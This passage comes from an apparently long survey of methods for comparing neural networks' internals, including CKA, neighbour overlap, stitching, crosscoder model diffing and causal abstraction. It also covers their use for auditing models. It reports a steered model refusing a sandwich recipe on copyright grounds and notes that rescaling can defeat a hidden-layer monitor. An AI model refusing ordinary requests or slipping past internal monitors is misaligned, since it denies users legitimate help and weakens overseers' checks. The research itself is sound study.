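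They also replaced single-input anchors with weighted averages of many inputs, using the same weights in every network, so the quirks of any one input matter less. To test the result, they trained a classifier on one network's descriptions and applied it to another network's without further training. The table gives F1 scores (in percent), which combine the rates of missed and false detections.

| Network tested | Classifier trained on | 2022 method | 2026 method | Classifier trained on the tested network's own activations |
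|---|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet (images) | ViT-S | 57 | 79 | 82 |
| ViT-S (images) | RexNet | 71 | 88 | 90 |
| French model (product reviews) | German model | 67 | 92 | 94 |
| English model (product reviews) | Chinese model | 72 | 88 | 90 |

A classifier that learned to recognise favourable reviews from a German model's descriptions can also recognise them from a French model's, even though nobody has interpreted either model's neurons. The method needs corresponding inputs, and for models in two languages somebody has to decide which texts correspond.

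The new similarity measure also has a drawback, because it ignores every invertible linear change of the axes, including the kind of stretching that could make a monitor on a hidden layer fail. Whether a stretched copy counts as having the same representation as the original therefore depends on which measure the examiner chooses.

### A measure of neighbours and a measure of the whole arrangement

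Researchers often want a single number for how alike two layers are. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, looks only at each input's surroundings. For every input, it takes the k inputs with the most similar activations in each network and counts how many appear in both lists:

mKNN = average over inputs of (shared neighbours / k).

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the whole arrangement. After shifting each network's activations so that they average zero, it computes the dot product of every pair of inputs. This gives one table per network, K and K′, with a row and a column for every input. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as long lists:

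CKA = Σ K(i, j) · K′(i, j) / ( √Σ K(i, j)² · √Σ K′(i, j)² ).

Here are two networks with only one neuron each, and its activation for six photographs.

| | Cat | Lynx | Car | Van | Ship | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Each photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so mKNN with k = 1 is 1. CKA, which equals the squared correlation for single neurons, is only 0.25, because network A puts the road vehicles in the middle and network B puts the animals there. The two CIFAR-10 networks with the shifting truck cluster differed in a similar way.

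Neither measure is zero for unrelated networks. If the neighbour lists are random, mKNN averages k/(n − 1) for n inputs, which is about 0.01 with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs. For CKA, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average after randomly re-pairing the inputs as

√(d · d′) / (n − 1),

where d and d′ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions in which their activations vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs, this average is 0.05 if both effective dimensions are 50 and 0.49 if both are 500. Larger networks tend to have wider layers, so they can look more alike by this measure even if they have nothing in common.

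### Do better networks become more alike inside?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a common model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision network processed each picture, a language model processed its caption, and mKNN with k = 10 tended to be higher for more capable language models. No network received both the picture and the caption, so the shared input in this experiment is a pair that a person matched.

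Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a paper from February, argued that part of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks. Wider layers raise CKA by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to search. Researchers usually report the best-matching pair, and two networks with 30 layers each provide 900 pairs to choose from. The paper corrects for both effects by calibration:

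1. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one.
2. Recompute the score for all pairs of layers and keep the highest, exactly as in the real comparison.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

Calibration can reverse a ranking. A pair of small networks with a score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10 has a calibrated score of 0.22, while a pair of large ones with a score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.40 has a calibrated score of 0.08.

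Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. However, the remaining correlation for CKA is still well above zero.

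In *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues also questioned the agreement on neighbours. An mKNN of 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs means that, on average, 1.35 of an input's ten neighbours matched. With so few pictures, two networks may pick the same neighbour only because nothing more similar is available. When the researchers searched among 15 million picture–caption pairs, mKNN fell to 0.008. In their illustration, a vision network and a language model make different but sensible choices. The vision network finds another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. The researchers concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the contents within them differently. They also found that the rise in mKNN levelled off for more recent language models.

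In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues pointed out that the February comparison had changed two things at once. mKNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two, they used minimum spanning trees, which provide a global measure that ignores distances. A tree is built by going through all pairs of inputs from the closest to the most distant, and linking a pair only if this joins two groups that are still separate. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

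After calibration, this overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally grew with their size, much as mKNN did. You et al. then gave less credit to a shared link if its length differed between the two networks. With a rule that gave 61% of the credit when the lengths differed by 5%, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Stricter rules also flattened the growth with model size. This evidence suggests that whether a measure uses distances matters more than whether it is local or global.

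#### The October reply

Shi and colleagues responded to all three papers. An input's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the spanning tree, so the tree measure partly measures the same thing as mKNN. In the example with six photographs, the two trees share three of their five links, and all three join nearest neighbours. In real pairs of vision and language models, links between nearest neighbours made up about 88% of the shared links. There were more remaining shared links than chance would produce, but it was unclear whether their number increased with model size. There is therefore much less evidence for global convergence than the tree scores suggest.

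mKNN falls on larger collections at least partly because a fixed number of neighbours, k, becomes a smaller share of the collection. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 pictures but the closest 0.00007% of 15 million, which is a much finer comparison. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the median mKNN between vision and language models dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085, but it stayed nearly constant if k grew in proportion, as Koepke and colleagues had reported earlier. The fall also depends partly on the networks, because two identical arrangements would keep an mKNN of 1 at every scale. Copies of one language model trained from different random seeds lost hardly any overlap in the larger collections.

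The most consequential argument is that the calibration may take the highest real score and the highest shuffled score from different layers. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.30 and would average 0.05 with shuffled captions, while a pair of much wider layers scores 0.27 and would average 0.25. The wide layers raise the threshold to about 0.25, so the 0.30 becomes a calibrated score of only 0.07. Calibrating the best-matching layers on their own would give 0.26. If the shuffled scores of the widest layers grow quickly with model size, the calibration can hide a real trend elsewhere in the network.

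Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision networks, using the best pair of layers.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers chose a layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question. This is fair, but their evidence has gaps. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each contributed only three sizes, and three models can fall into any particular order by chance one time in six. For LLaMA-1, the trend also reversed when they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the highest-scoring one, contrary to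 their prediction, so choosing the maximum can't fully explain the reversal in that family.

Another of their results undermines confidence in all of these trends. The original method limits extreme activations before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for BLOOMZ, using the same networks and pictures, the correlation with model size in the middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. The finding that vision and language models share more neighbours than chance would produce is much more secure than any claim about whether this sharing increases.

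A shared reality may not be what makes two training runs agree, either. Shi and colleagues repeatedly trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs met the chosen standards for neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they learned from. With it, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples upwards. Consistent with this, Braun and colleagues found that small weights fix the similarities between representations. Ordinary image networks were less sensitive to weight decay. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without it, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

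### Joining part of one network to part of another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. An examiner cuts both networks at some layer, keeps the front of one and the end of the other, and trains a small layer to connect them while everything else stays frozen. The connecting layer usually just multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. If the combined network still classifies well, the examiner counts the two representations as compatible. The experiments with relative representations were a version of this without the connecting layer. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) links stitching to measures like CKA by proving that the similarity of two representations can limit the combined network's error.

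Successfully joining two networks doesn't reliably show that their representations are similar. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) reports that image classifiers could be joined to networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even to random noise arranged in clusters. This is probably because the connecting layer only has to move each cluster to a region that the end network assigns to a particular class, which it can do whether the cluster came from images or random noise.

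Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, studied a less extreme case. They added a coloured pixel to every training picture, with a different colour for each class. A network trained on these pictures relied on the pixel so heavily that it did only slightly better than chance on ordinary ones. Yet when they joined the front of this network to the end of a normal classifier and supplied pictures with the pixel, the standard method showed high similarity between the two networks in the later layers. The join worked because both networks separated the classes, even though one used the coloured pixel and the other used the animal in the picture.

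Their remedy uses pairs of inputs that the front network represents almost identically. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the image until its representation nearly matches that of a real photograph. The researchers then train the connecting layer on these artificial images to make the combined network respond as the complete end network does. If both networks rely on the same features, an artificial image that one treats as a cat should also be treated as a cat by the other. This did not happen with the network that relied on the pixel, and the measured similarity dropped to chance.

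The same test revealed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to a picture, although the standard method had rated the two kinds as similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of how similar two networks are. They could only check that the results made sense in cases where they had planted the difference themselves, and they tested only image classifiers.

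### Looking for the differences

An examiner can't tell from a similarity score of 0.6 which inputs the two networks treat differently. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces a method, RDX, that searches for groups of inputs that are close together in network A but far apart in network B.

For each input, RDX ranks all the others by distance, so that D_A(i, j) = 1 means that j is the nearest neighbour of i in network A. It then computes

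G(i, j) = tanh( γ · (D_A(i, j) − D_B(i, j)) / min(D_A(i, j), D_B(i, j)) ),

where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it approaches those limits. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. A change in rank from 500 to 600 gives a ratio of −0.2, whereas a change from 1 to 101 gives −100. Finally, the method looks for clusters of inputs with strongly negative values and displays each as a grid of 9 to 25 images.

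In one experiment, Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two training stages of a network that recognised handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, with 94% accuracy at the earlier stage and 98% at the later one. A standard method extracted concepts from each stage separately and illustrated them with the best-fitting images. It produced nearly the same pictures for both stages, because the clearest examples were the ones on which the stages agreed. RDX instead found digits that the earlier stage placed close together and the later stage kept apart. The researchers also applied RDX to pairs of larger vision models, such as DINO and its successor DINOv2, using photographs from easily confused classes.

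RDX is scored by the share of image pairs in its grids that are closer in one network than in the other. It uses the same distance ranks to choose the images, so a high score mainly confirms that the search worked. RDX can compare two networks without interpreting either, but someone still has to interpret each grid by saying what its images have in common, and two people may describe the same grid differently.

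### A dictionary with shared and exclusive sections

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) searched for differences between language models of different designs. Their tool, the crosscoder, extends the sparse autoencoder by learning one dictionary of features, or candidate concepts, for two models at once. It receives both models' activations for the same text and learns to reconstruct them from a small number of features, each with one direction in the first model and another in the second.

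An ordinary crosscoder favours features that help reconstruct both models, so it tends to miss what is unique to one. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides the fact that English has no word for it. The paper's new version of the crosscoder has one section for features that both models share and a separate section for each model's exclusive features, which can't contribute to reconstructing the other model.

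Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the dictionaries on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Half of the text came from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They tested what a feature does by strengthening or weakening it while the model generated text, a technique called steering.

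| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Propaganda in favour of the government | Discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims that the United States is superior | No clear effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts to reproduce song lyrics, but mostly invents them |
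| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Propaganda in favour of the government | Less censorship |

The copyright feature is the most impressive result because the researchers didn't know about this difference beforehand, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political differences. The DeepSeek result is weaker confirmation than it may seem, since that model was built on a version of Qwen3-8B.

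Several checks support the findings. The researchers took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, which they had found without the dictionary, and translated it into Qwen through the shared section. Qwen then flattered its users in much the same way, so the shared section seems to match the models correctly. To check that a feature was exclusive, they trained a separate linear map between the two models, used it to carry the feature across, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the effects were. Every feature in the table received the highest possible exclusivity score. The researchers also steered the models with the two political features from the first comparison, using 30 prompts for each. Each feature changed the answers of the model it belonged to and had almost no effect on the other model.

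Most of the features the tool labels as exclusive don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In a simulation where the researchers knew which concepts were exclusive, the new dictionary found more of them than the ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually wrongly labelled more features as exclusive too, including some for concepts that both simulated models had. Results also varied between training runs. Across five runs, some with smaller exclusive sections, the party alignment feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

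Anthropic suggests using the tool to check a new version of a model against the previous one, and says the tool might have caught the excessive flattery that appeared in a 2025 update of GPT-4o. This is plausible but untested, and preliminary experiments provide some evidence against it. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the tool can work poorly when comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself. Anthropic had also not yet applied the tool to its most capable models.

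#### Where names come back in

Putting a feature in the shared or exclusive section doesn't require naming it. An automated system describes each feature afterwards, and the researchers pick out the descriptions that sound worrying, so a dangerous feature with a harmless description would never reach the steering stage. The descriptions can also be imprecise. The system labelled one GPT-OSS-20B feature "OpenAI", but strengthening it made the model claim to be ChatGPT.

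Jiralerspong and Bricken found that Qwen has a distinct direction for party alignment with no linear counterpart in Llama, and that this direction affects what Qwen writes. They stress that calling the feature "exclusive" doesn't mean that Llama lacks the concept. Llama may still be able to describe the party's positions.

### The choice of inputs

The language models also split text into different tokens, so the researchers had to construct shared inputs by widening the stretches of text until they lined up across the two models. Picture–caption pairs and reviews in two languages depend even more on someone's judgement about which items correspond.

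The choice of inputs matters as much as giving both models the same ones. If none of the 100 million pairs had come from text about copyright, the dictionary would have been very unlikely to find the refusal feature, and both models might have seemed alike in that respect. Likewise, activations recorded from the lava-crossing agents only where there are guardrails may not show how the agents differ.

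A comparison of internals therefore holds only for the inputs, layers and measure used to produce it. An examiner can report that, in the middle layers and on this mixture of web pages and chats, GPT-OSS-20B has a direction for refusing copyright requests with no linear counterpart in the DeepSeek model. It would take another experiment to find out whether the DeepSeek model has a nonlinear equivalent, or one in a later layer.

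## Testing whether two systems use the same method without naming it

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that give the same answers on every input but reach them in different ways. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and returning the pixel's colour. The finished picture is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour, which no test of a language model could provide. Each hidden neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, which shows what the neuron contributes.

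Two of the networks draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, a visitor chose the most interesting, and a program made the next generation by altering the weights of the networks behind the chosen pictures and sometimes adding neurons. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything resembling a skull. The researchers gave the other network the same architecture with random weights, then trained it by stochastic gradient descent to copy the finished picture.

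In the evolved network, the neurons' pictures become symmetric in the early layers and mostly stay that way. Separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull do not match in any of the 12 layers before the output.

### Changing one weight at a time

The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture after each change. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the face stays much the same. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorts the picture with no recognisable pattern and nearly always breaks its symmetry.

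Someone has to judge by eye whether a change is meaningful. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples they printed to show both networks at their best while still representing most weights, and published the complete set. They also checked whether the trained network looks disordered only because individual neurons are the wrong axes to inspect. The contrast between the networks remained when they used other axes and when they changed all the weights at once in random directions. They found the same kind of disorder with two other Picbreeder images and with networks that used only ReLU neurons.

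The neurons' pictures are better evidence of different methods than the effects of weight changes are, because a difference in scale can alter those effects but can't make a symmetric picture lopsided. For example, the stretched linear network differed from its original only in scale, yet errors in the weights affected the two networks differently.

Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms draw the left and right halves when one could draw both, and entangled because features that should vary independently change together. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, even in large models, and that these representations make models worse at generalising, creating and learning new things. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which takes up the hypothesis, cites the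 adaptability of Picbreeder networks as evidence that their representations are unified.

For large models, the evidence is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 all three times for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed all three times when asked to do the same with the words of a sentence. Kumar and colleagues infer that these models had separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. However, three trials are very few, and GPT-4o may have changed extra words in the sentence to keep it grammatical.

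The cited studies of models' internals give somewhat better support. A network trained on the board game Othello tracked the board using many local rules, such as one that applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied. Language models also do arithmetic partly through rules of thumb that work only for certain ranges of numbers. These findings show that networks can succeed by combining many narrow rules, but not how common this is or how much it limits them.

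GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals, but more correct answers wouldn't show whether it uses a single method to add. Kumar and colleagues point out that its methods of adding might have merged into one, or that it might still have several that now cover more cases. To find out which, an examiner needs to look inside the model and needs a definition of what it means for a network to use a method.

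### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction provides such a definition. A network implements an algorithm if changes to the network have the same effects as corresponding changes to the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It shows two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for it has three steps:

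1. B1: are the first two objects the same?
2. B2: are the last two objects the same?
3. Answer "yes" if B1 and B2 agree, and "no" otherwise.

The following network, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, solves the puzzle when every object is a 0 or a 1:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)
answer "yes" if h1 + h2 = h3 + h4.

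To check whether h1 and h2 together play the role of B1, an examiner runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. The examiner then runs the network on the base again, but replaces h1 and h2 with their values from the source, and does the same with B1 in the algorithm.

| Run | Input | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | Network | B1 | B2 | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | no | same | different | no |
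| Source | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | no | different | same | no |
| Base with the replacement | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | different | different | yes |

Neither input produces "yes" by itself, so the fact that the network and the algorithm both switch to "yes" is informative. If the examiner had replaced only h1, which is 0 in both runs, the network would still have output "no", so h1 alone does not correspond to B1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements on which the network and the algorithm agree.

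Trained networks rarely keep a variable in a distinct group of neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to the layer's activations, replace some of the transformed numbers, and then undo the transformation. A computer can search for the map that gives the highest accuracy. In a network trained on the puzzle, no group of neurons corresponded to B1 and B2, but Geiger and colleagues report that rotating the layer's activations was enough to find both variables.

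*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) cautions that matching effects alone don't show where each variable is in the network. Locating the variables also requires assigning each one its own part of the network.

### Why an unrestricted map proves nothing

Suppose another circuit solves the puzzle by calculating the answer directly from all four objects. It also calculates B1 but doesn't use it. It never calculates B2, but B1 and the answer together determine B2. If the first pair matches, for example, an answer of "yes" means the second pair matches too. An alignment map can therefore present the circuit's two variables, B1 and the answer, as B1 and B2.

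To change B1 without changing B2, the examiner must then change the answer as well. The circuit's output changes exactly as the three-step algorithm predicts, but only because the map computed the new answer and wrote it into the circuit. This example, also adapted from Geiger and colleagues, shows how the calculation can happen in the map instead of the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a map nearly always exists. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map makes them match perfectly, provided that:

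- the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in each layer;
- every answer can result from some pattern of activations in each layer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

The proof builds the map layer by layer, roughly as follows.

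1. Because no two inputs share a pattern of activations, the pattern identifies the input.
2. The map can therefore look up the input, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable and put it in one place. It stores everything else it will need in the spare neurons.
3. After a replacement, these numbers together determine what the algorithm would answer.
4. Some pattern of activations makes the network give that answer, and the map is built so that undoing it produces such a pattern.

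The network contributes little beyond distinguishing the inputs and being able to give every answer. Sutter and colleagues found that computers could learn such maps in practice. On the puzzle with two pairs, their most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even for untrained networks with random weights.

They also tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable recorded the order of the two names. Complex maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. For the largest model, the match was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

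The maps failed when the researchers trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. We wouldn't expect a map that has only memorised how to produce the right answers to work for new names, so this test can expose some false matches. Some algorithms were also hard to match. One that copied the first object before computing the answer stayed at around 50%, probably because the maps weren't complex enough.

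### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training at about the same pace as the model's own performance, which suggests the maps depended on something the model had learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also perform part of the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to choose how complex a map should be.

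Whether the restriction is reasonable depends on how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues argue that later layers can easily use what a linear map can extract. They mention small networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, but knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model both stores nonlinearly and uses in its calculations. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as nonlinear, while Geiger and colleagues count it as a linear feature with more than one dimension, so the two papers differ partly over what "linear" means.

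Geiger and colleagues also respond to the theorem in another way. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because each map gives real control over the network's answers, but they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who uses the three-step algorithm to solve the puzzle with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. Tests on new inputs can therefore help us choose between maps, since a contrived map is unlikely to carry over to arrows.

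A linear map can also produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". An added neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman, but it is not connected to anything later in the model. Let a layer's state be (g, n), where g is the added neuron and the model writes "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive.

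"The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5)
"The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5)

The model continues both with "is". Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one of them points along (1, 1), and copy the coordinate on that axis from the woman's sentence to the man's. This adds (1, 1) to the man's state:

(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5).

Since n is now positive, the model writes "are". Copying in the other direction gives (0, −1.5), and the model writes "is". An examiner who tried only these two replacements would find that the model perfectly matches a wrong algorithm, in which women take plural verbs. In this simple case, the examiner could catch the mistake by checking the model's ordinary answers. But Sutter and colleagues also found such spurious features in real models, on tasks of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible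 than rotations.

Matching two networks to one algorithm is weak evidence that they use the same method, unless the maps between the networks and the algorithm are simple and the match holds on new inputs and under further checks. Someone also has to think of the algorithm first.

### Comparing families of networks

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks use the same method, without specifying what that method is. They call this relation interpretive equivalence. Two methods are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample of them.

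1. Find parts of each network that make no difference to its performance on the task.
2. Alter or disable some of these parts to create variants. Since the parts are irrelevant, the variants should still use the original method.
3. Take two variants of network A and one of network B. Score 1 if the first variant of A is at least as similar internally to its sibling as to the variant of B, and 0 otherwise.
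4. Repeat step 3 with the two networks' roles exchanged.
5. Do this n times, add all the scores to get s, and calculate

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the families are indistinguishable, siblings are closer in about half of comparisons, so s/n is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. If siblings are closer in 80% of comparisons, s/n is 1.6 and congruity is 0.4. If they are always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

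Sun and Toneva measure similarity by checking how well a linear transformation can turn each network's activations into the other's. A stretched copy of a network therefore counts as the same as the original. The siblings provide a baseline for how much two networks that use the same method can differ, which a single similarity score lacks.

They first tried the score on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs to solve it. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks that neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The two programs that don't begin by sorting look for repeated numbers, one directly and the other after replacing each number with a count of the smaller ones in the list.

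A compiler turned the programs into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Sun and Toneva then trained 100 networks to implement each solution. The networks had two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 were right at least 96% of the time, so the methods could barely be told apart by their scores.

Congruity was high between networks that used the same solution. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting solutions and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The 0.43 average appears to include each solution's comparison with itself, so different sorting solutions probably scored lower. The score still separated the broad approaches almost completely and showed some overlap among solutions with the same first step.

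### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had traced which attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) each model used for this task. They had concluded that the small and medium GPT-2 models shared one mechanism and Pythia models of all sizes shared another.

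For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by changing heads outside the known mechanism. They replaced each head's output with its output when the two names in the sentence were swapped. They measured similarity on 200 sentences. The last column below shows the share of comparisons in which siblings were closer, calculated from the average scores.

| Comparison | Average congruity | Siblings closer |
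|---|---|---|
| Within the two model families | 0.73 and 0.92 | about 64% and 54% |
| Between GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.13 | about 94% |

The scores agree with the earlier findings, except that Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to the medium GPT-2, and Pythia-410M to the small one. Sun and Toneva suggest the heads that copy the correct name to the output may be subtly alike in these models, but they don't test this.

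The difference between families has other possible causes. Models in one family also share a tokeniser, a general design and much of their training data, which could make their activations more alike whatever method they use. A better test would include models from one family that use different methods, or models from different families that use the same method. The permutation networks come closer to this, because networks with the same method varied greatly in size.

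Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate internal similarity to method. In simplified form, they are

difference in method ≥ (d − e) / (L + 1)
difference in method ≤ d + e′ + κ₁ + κ₂.

Here d is the distance between the two networks' representations, and e and e′ are error terms that include any difference in the networks' outputs. L limits how much a small change in a network's workings can change its representations, and κ₁ and κ₂ measure how widely the implementations of each method vary. A large d therefore implies different methods, as long as L is not too large, but a small d implies similar methods only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small too. When one method allows many different implementations, Sun and Toneva's proof therefore supports weaker conclusions from a small d than from a large one.

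### How much the test depends on readings

An examiner can run the test without describing the method or naming any concepts, but must know which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task. Sun and Toneva point out that finding these parts is easier than finding the whole mechanism, since an examiner can disable parts one at a time and see whether the answers change. In principle, this requires no reading of the network's internal concepts.

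In their comparison of language models, the researchers took the relevant heads from earlier interpretive work and relied on that work's conclusions to judge whether the scores were right. The permutation experiment also depended on known methods, because they trained every variant to implement a program they had written. Neither experiment shows how well the score works on a model that nobody has interpreted.

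Disabling parts one at a time can also give the wrong result. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disabling one changes nothing, and both will seem irrelevant. A variant that lacks both would no longer use the original method. A part that matters only for unusual inputs will also seem irrelevant if the examiner's sentences don't include any.

The examiner also decides how much to alter. If the changes are tiny, siblings are almost identical, so nearly any other network will differ more and congruity will be close to 0, even if the methods are the same. If the changes are so large that siblings differ as much as unrelated networks, congruity will be close to 1. Comparing scores from different experiments is therefore risky. In GPT-2, for example, Sun and Toneva found a congruity of 0.48 between naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next word in ordinary text. That is higher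 than the average among the four sorting solutions, but it would be strange to conclude that these two tasks have more in common than two ways of checking a sorted list.

Sun and Toneva prove that if any level of description is allowed, two networks with the same outputs on a task always count as equivalent, because "turn this input into that output" describes both. An examiner therefore has to decide how much detail counts as part of the method, and in this test does so by choosing which changes should preserve the method. The four permutation solutions that sort the list use one method at a coarse level of description and four at a finer level.

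Sun and Toneva hope that a high score will let researchers study a small model, such as Pythia-160M, and apply the interpretation to a larger one, such as Pythia-2.8B. Earlier work supports this transfer. But Pythia-160M also scored unexpectedly high with GPT-2 Medium, which uses a different mechanism according to that work. Without the earlier work, a researcher might have applied the interpretation to the wrong model family.

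## Safety tests given to several current models

To compare how safe different models are, developers usually start by putting them in the same scenario, a written situation with simulated emails, files or tools, and recording what each one does. They can then compare the recorded actions without first matching the models' internal mechanisms.

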